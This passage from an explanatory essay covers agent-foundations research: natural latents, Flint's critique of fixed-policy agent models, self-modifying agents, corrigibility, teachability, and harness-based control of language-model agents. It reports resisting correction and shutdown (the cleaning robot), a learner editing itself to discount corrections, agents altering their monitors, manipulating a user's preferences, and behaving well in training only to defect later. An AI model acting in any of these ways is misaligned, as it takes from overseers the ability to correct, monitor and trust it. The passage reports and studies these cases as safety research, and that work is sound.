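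*The Plan* calls natural latents a major foothold and lists what they leave open. They identify the information that matters at a distance, but not how to represent it, what laws connect the high-level quantities, or how to generate a realistic low-level state from a high-level description. Even less is understood about how neural networks represent the structure of the world. Wentworth needs to know this because he hopes to find a suitable goal among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the AI's search towards it. His approach also assumes that the AI contains a search that can be redirected.

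One reader of *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so they may come naturally to humans but not to AI systems. Demski objects that Wentworth starts with an agent that takes in information once and makes one decision, whereas the problem of trusting a successor arises only for agents that persist and change. Wentworth replies that people knew cats had goals long before anyone knew about evolution, so it should be possible to understand an agent before understanding what produced it. Even with a complete theory of abstraction, two robots with the same accurate model of the world could still disagree about whether to treat a twin's action as their own, and Wentworth leaves that question to decision theory.

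### Flint's case against the fixed policy

Alex Flint argued in 2021 that researchers should look for a model that isn't based on agents. Flint mainly objects to the assumption that an agent's policy never changes, which can mislead designers as well as machines that apply it to themselves.

A designer who expects a finished AI to have a fixed decision rule will see its release as the moment people hand over control. The designer must then either solve every philosophical and technical problem beforehand or release a powerful system whose behaviour people might not approve of. Flint considers this a false choice, because people could build machines whose rules they keep revising, of which Cursor Tab is a modest example. But this works only if a more powerful machine would also let people revise it.

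Flint also warns that designers who concentrate on the decision rule neglect the sensors, motors and computers that carry it out. The cleaning robot's worn motor, for example, made the cautious policy less valuable even though the program was intact. A machine that models itself as a fixed rule might attribute such a fault to its environment. Like the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, it might also upgrade its hardware without expecting the upgrade to affect how it makes decisions.

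Flint expects that a machine of this kind would be baffled by human correction, since it would have no notion of anyone changing its rule. In the formal models, however, an agent that doesn't know its rule can be changed accepts correction, while an agent that knows this resists it. Giving a machine a more accurate picture of how it can change might therefore make it harder to correct.

One way to repair the agent model is to let some actions modify the policy. Flint replies that if every part of the policy can change, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold. A neural network's weights can change without causing this problem, because the learning algorithm is itself a fixed policy that maps histories to actions. Everitt and colleagues go further and let the agent replace its policy at every step, and they still prove theorems. But their model keeps an initial policy, chosen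 by the agent's designers, and an interpreter that always turns a given name into the same policy. If water could damage the interpreter, the name for a cautious policy might start to produce a reckless one. The agent would then no longer know which policy it was installing, and the proof that it chooses good successors would fail.

Orseau and Ring remove the interpreter as well. They can still define an agent's value, because the environment's rule doesn't change, but after the first step there is no policy left to optimise. Flint's claim is therefore too strong for models that keep a fixed mechanism for changing the policy, but about right for models in which only the environment's rule stays fixed, since most of the useful theorems about policies don't carry over to them.

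Dropping the assumption also makes it harder to learn what people value. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer one reward function that explains someone's behaviour. If the function could change arbitrarily from one step to the next, it could explain any behaviour. But a machine that assumes fixed values will misread a child whose values change as she grows up. Flint acknowledges that limiting how fast values can change might help.

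Flint doesn't supply a replacement for the agent model, but Demski's *What, if not agency?* (2025) explains one that a researcher named Sahil is trying to develop. On the usual view, an agent is something that thrives almost anywhere you put it. Sahil wants designers to aim for *co-agency*, meaning technology that helps almost any user thrive, more like a robotic exosuit than a robot superhero. Designers would fit AI into *networks of care*. When someone has an infection, for example, the immune system responds first, then the patient, the family and eventually several doctors. Describing such a network doesn't require deciding where one agent ends and another begins. But Sahil's account doesn't yet include anything like the Bellman equation for working out what a network will do.

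The proposal also depends on AI systems not turning against people in the next few years. Sahil expects competent self-protection to arrive late, because an AI has little connection to its own hardware. For example, a simulated person would try to keep their simulated body warm and ignore the temperature of the processor. Demski is sceptical, since telling the simulated person about the processor might be enough to make them care about it. Some of the agents that METR and OpenAI described in 2026 altered the systems monitoring them, which is another reason not to rely on a delay, even if self-protection wasn't their motive.

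### Guarantees, correction and internal structure

Tests of an AI system's behaviour are evidence about the policy acting at the time. Once the agent has rewritten its tools or installed a successor, that evidence may no longer apply. Wang and colleagues accept that controlling behaviour is a valid strategy for fixed systems. They want a self-modifying system to also be *teachable*, so that corrections still change how it behaves in new situations after any permitted edits.

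In one example, a learner responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and edits itself to give corrections less weight. If each edit halves that weight, after ten edits the same correction changes the learner only about a thousandth as much, though its task scores might be no lower.

In their experiment with two classifiers, longer training also increased the gap between test and training loss from 0.030 to 0.058, but the spreads of 0.034 and 0.037 make this weak evidence too. Their practical proposals don't depend on this result. One is to give a system a fixed batch of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes, and another is to reserve some of its capacity for corrections alone. The measurement also applies only to the current system, so developers would have to repeat it after every edit or restrict which edits the agent could make.

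A system that can learn from correction may still have a reason to avoid it. A system is *corrigible* if it allows people to modify it, or even helps them do so. Suppose the cleaning robot is a realistic agent, and its owner now prefers quiet and wants to install a rule that never cleans. By the robot's current reward function, the cautious policy is worth 8.47 and the new rule 0. The robot would therefore accept any loss below 8.47 to stop her, even though it has no separate desire to survive.

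If the robot instead tries to satisfy whatever its owner wants, it has less reason to resist her but may have a reason to change what she wants. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it, and people who took it could be much easier to satisfy. Wyeth thinks researchers in the field overstate their confusion, but considers corrigibility difficult and perhaps really confusing.

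Two systems can also behave alike for different reasons, as the lookup table and the planner did. *Think carefully before calling RL policies “agents”* challenges the assumption that reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce networks that plan internally. It attributes the assumption partly to terminology, since the field began calling its policies "agents" for unrelated reasons. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), a literature review, finds the label useful but warns that it can obscure how language models work. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) would reserve the word for systems with internal structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. That would exclude a lookup table that copied an agent's every action.

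The difference matters most when conditions change. A network that has learned only habits may fail in a new situation, while one that searches for ways to reach a goal may pursue it competently, even if the goal matched its training reward only by coincidence. Testing may not reveal which kind of network it is. A program that behaves well exactly ten thousand times and then misbehaves would pass ten thousand tests. Demski and Garrabrant point out that good average performance is little comfort if an optimizer behaves well to get through training, because it can deviate just once, when that does the most damage.

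### When a fixed policy is accurate enough

Many engineers can ignore these problems. Flint agrees that the agent model suits a program that plays Atari games and works well enough for designing a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner's memory cells constantly change physically, but its circuits keep each one within the range that counts as a 0 or a 1, so it runs the same program every time it is switched on.

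The effect of a rare fault is easy to estimate. Suppose that each step carries a one in a million chance that something permanently replaces the cleaning robot's program with the worst possible one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the cautious policy's value of 8.47 would be too high by less than 0.001. This estimate would be useless for an agent that edits itself deliberately, because its edits would be frequent and would depend on its goals.

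Engineers can also build a machine so that its policy stays separate from the rest of the world. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes today's language-model agents this way. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and controls permissions, memory, retries and stopping. Because everything the model does passes through this narrow channel, developers can log its actions, restrict its tools, run its code in a sandbox and change the rules without retraining the model.

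The separation makes agents sensitive to small changes in how the harness formats its prompts. A poor harness can also hide a model's abilities, so a minor repair may reveal some that nobody tested. The channel also doesn't show everything that happens inside the model, since the reasoning a model writes down may be plausible but have had little to do with its choice.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that the separation will weaken unless developers deliberately preserve it. Models trained by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use learn for themselves when to retry, what to remember and when to stop, which makes them better at long tasks. A limit on retries, once a line of code that developers could read and change, becomes a learned tendency stored in the weights. Developers can then discover it only by testing the model or working out what its weights do.
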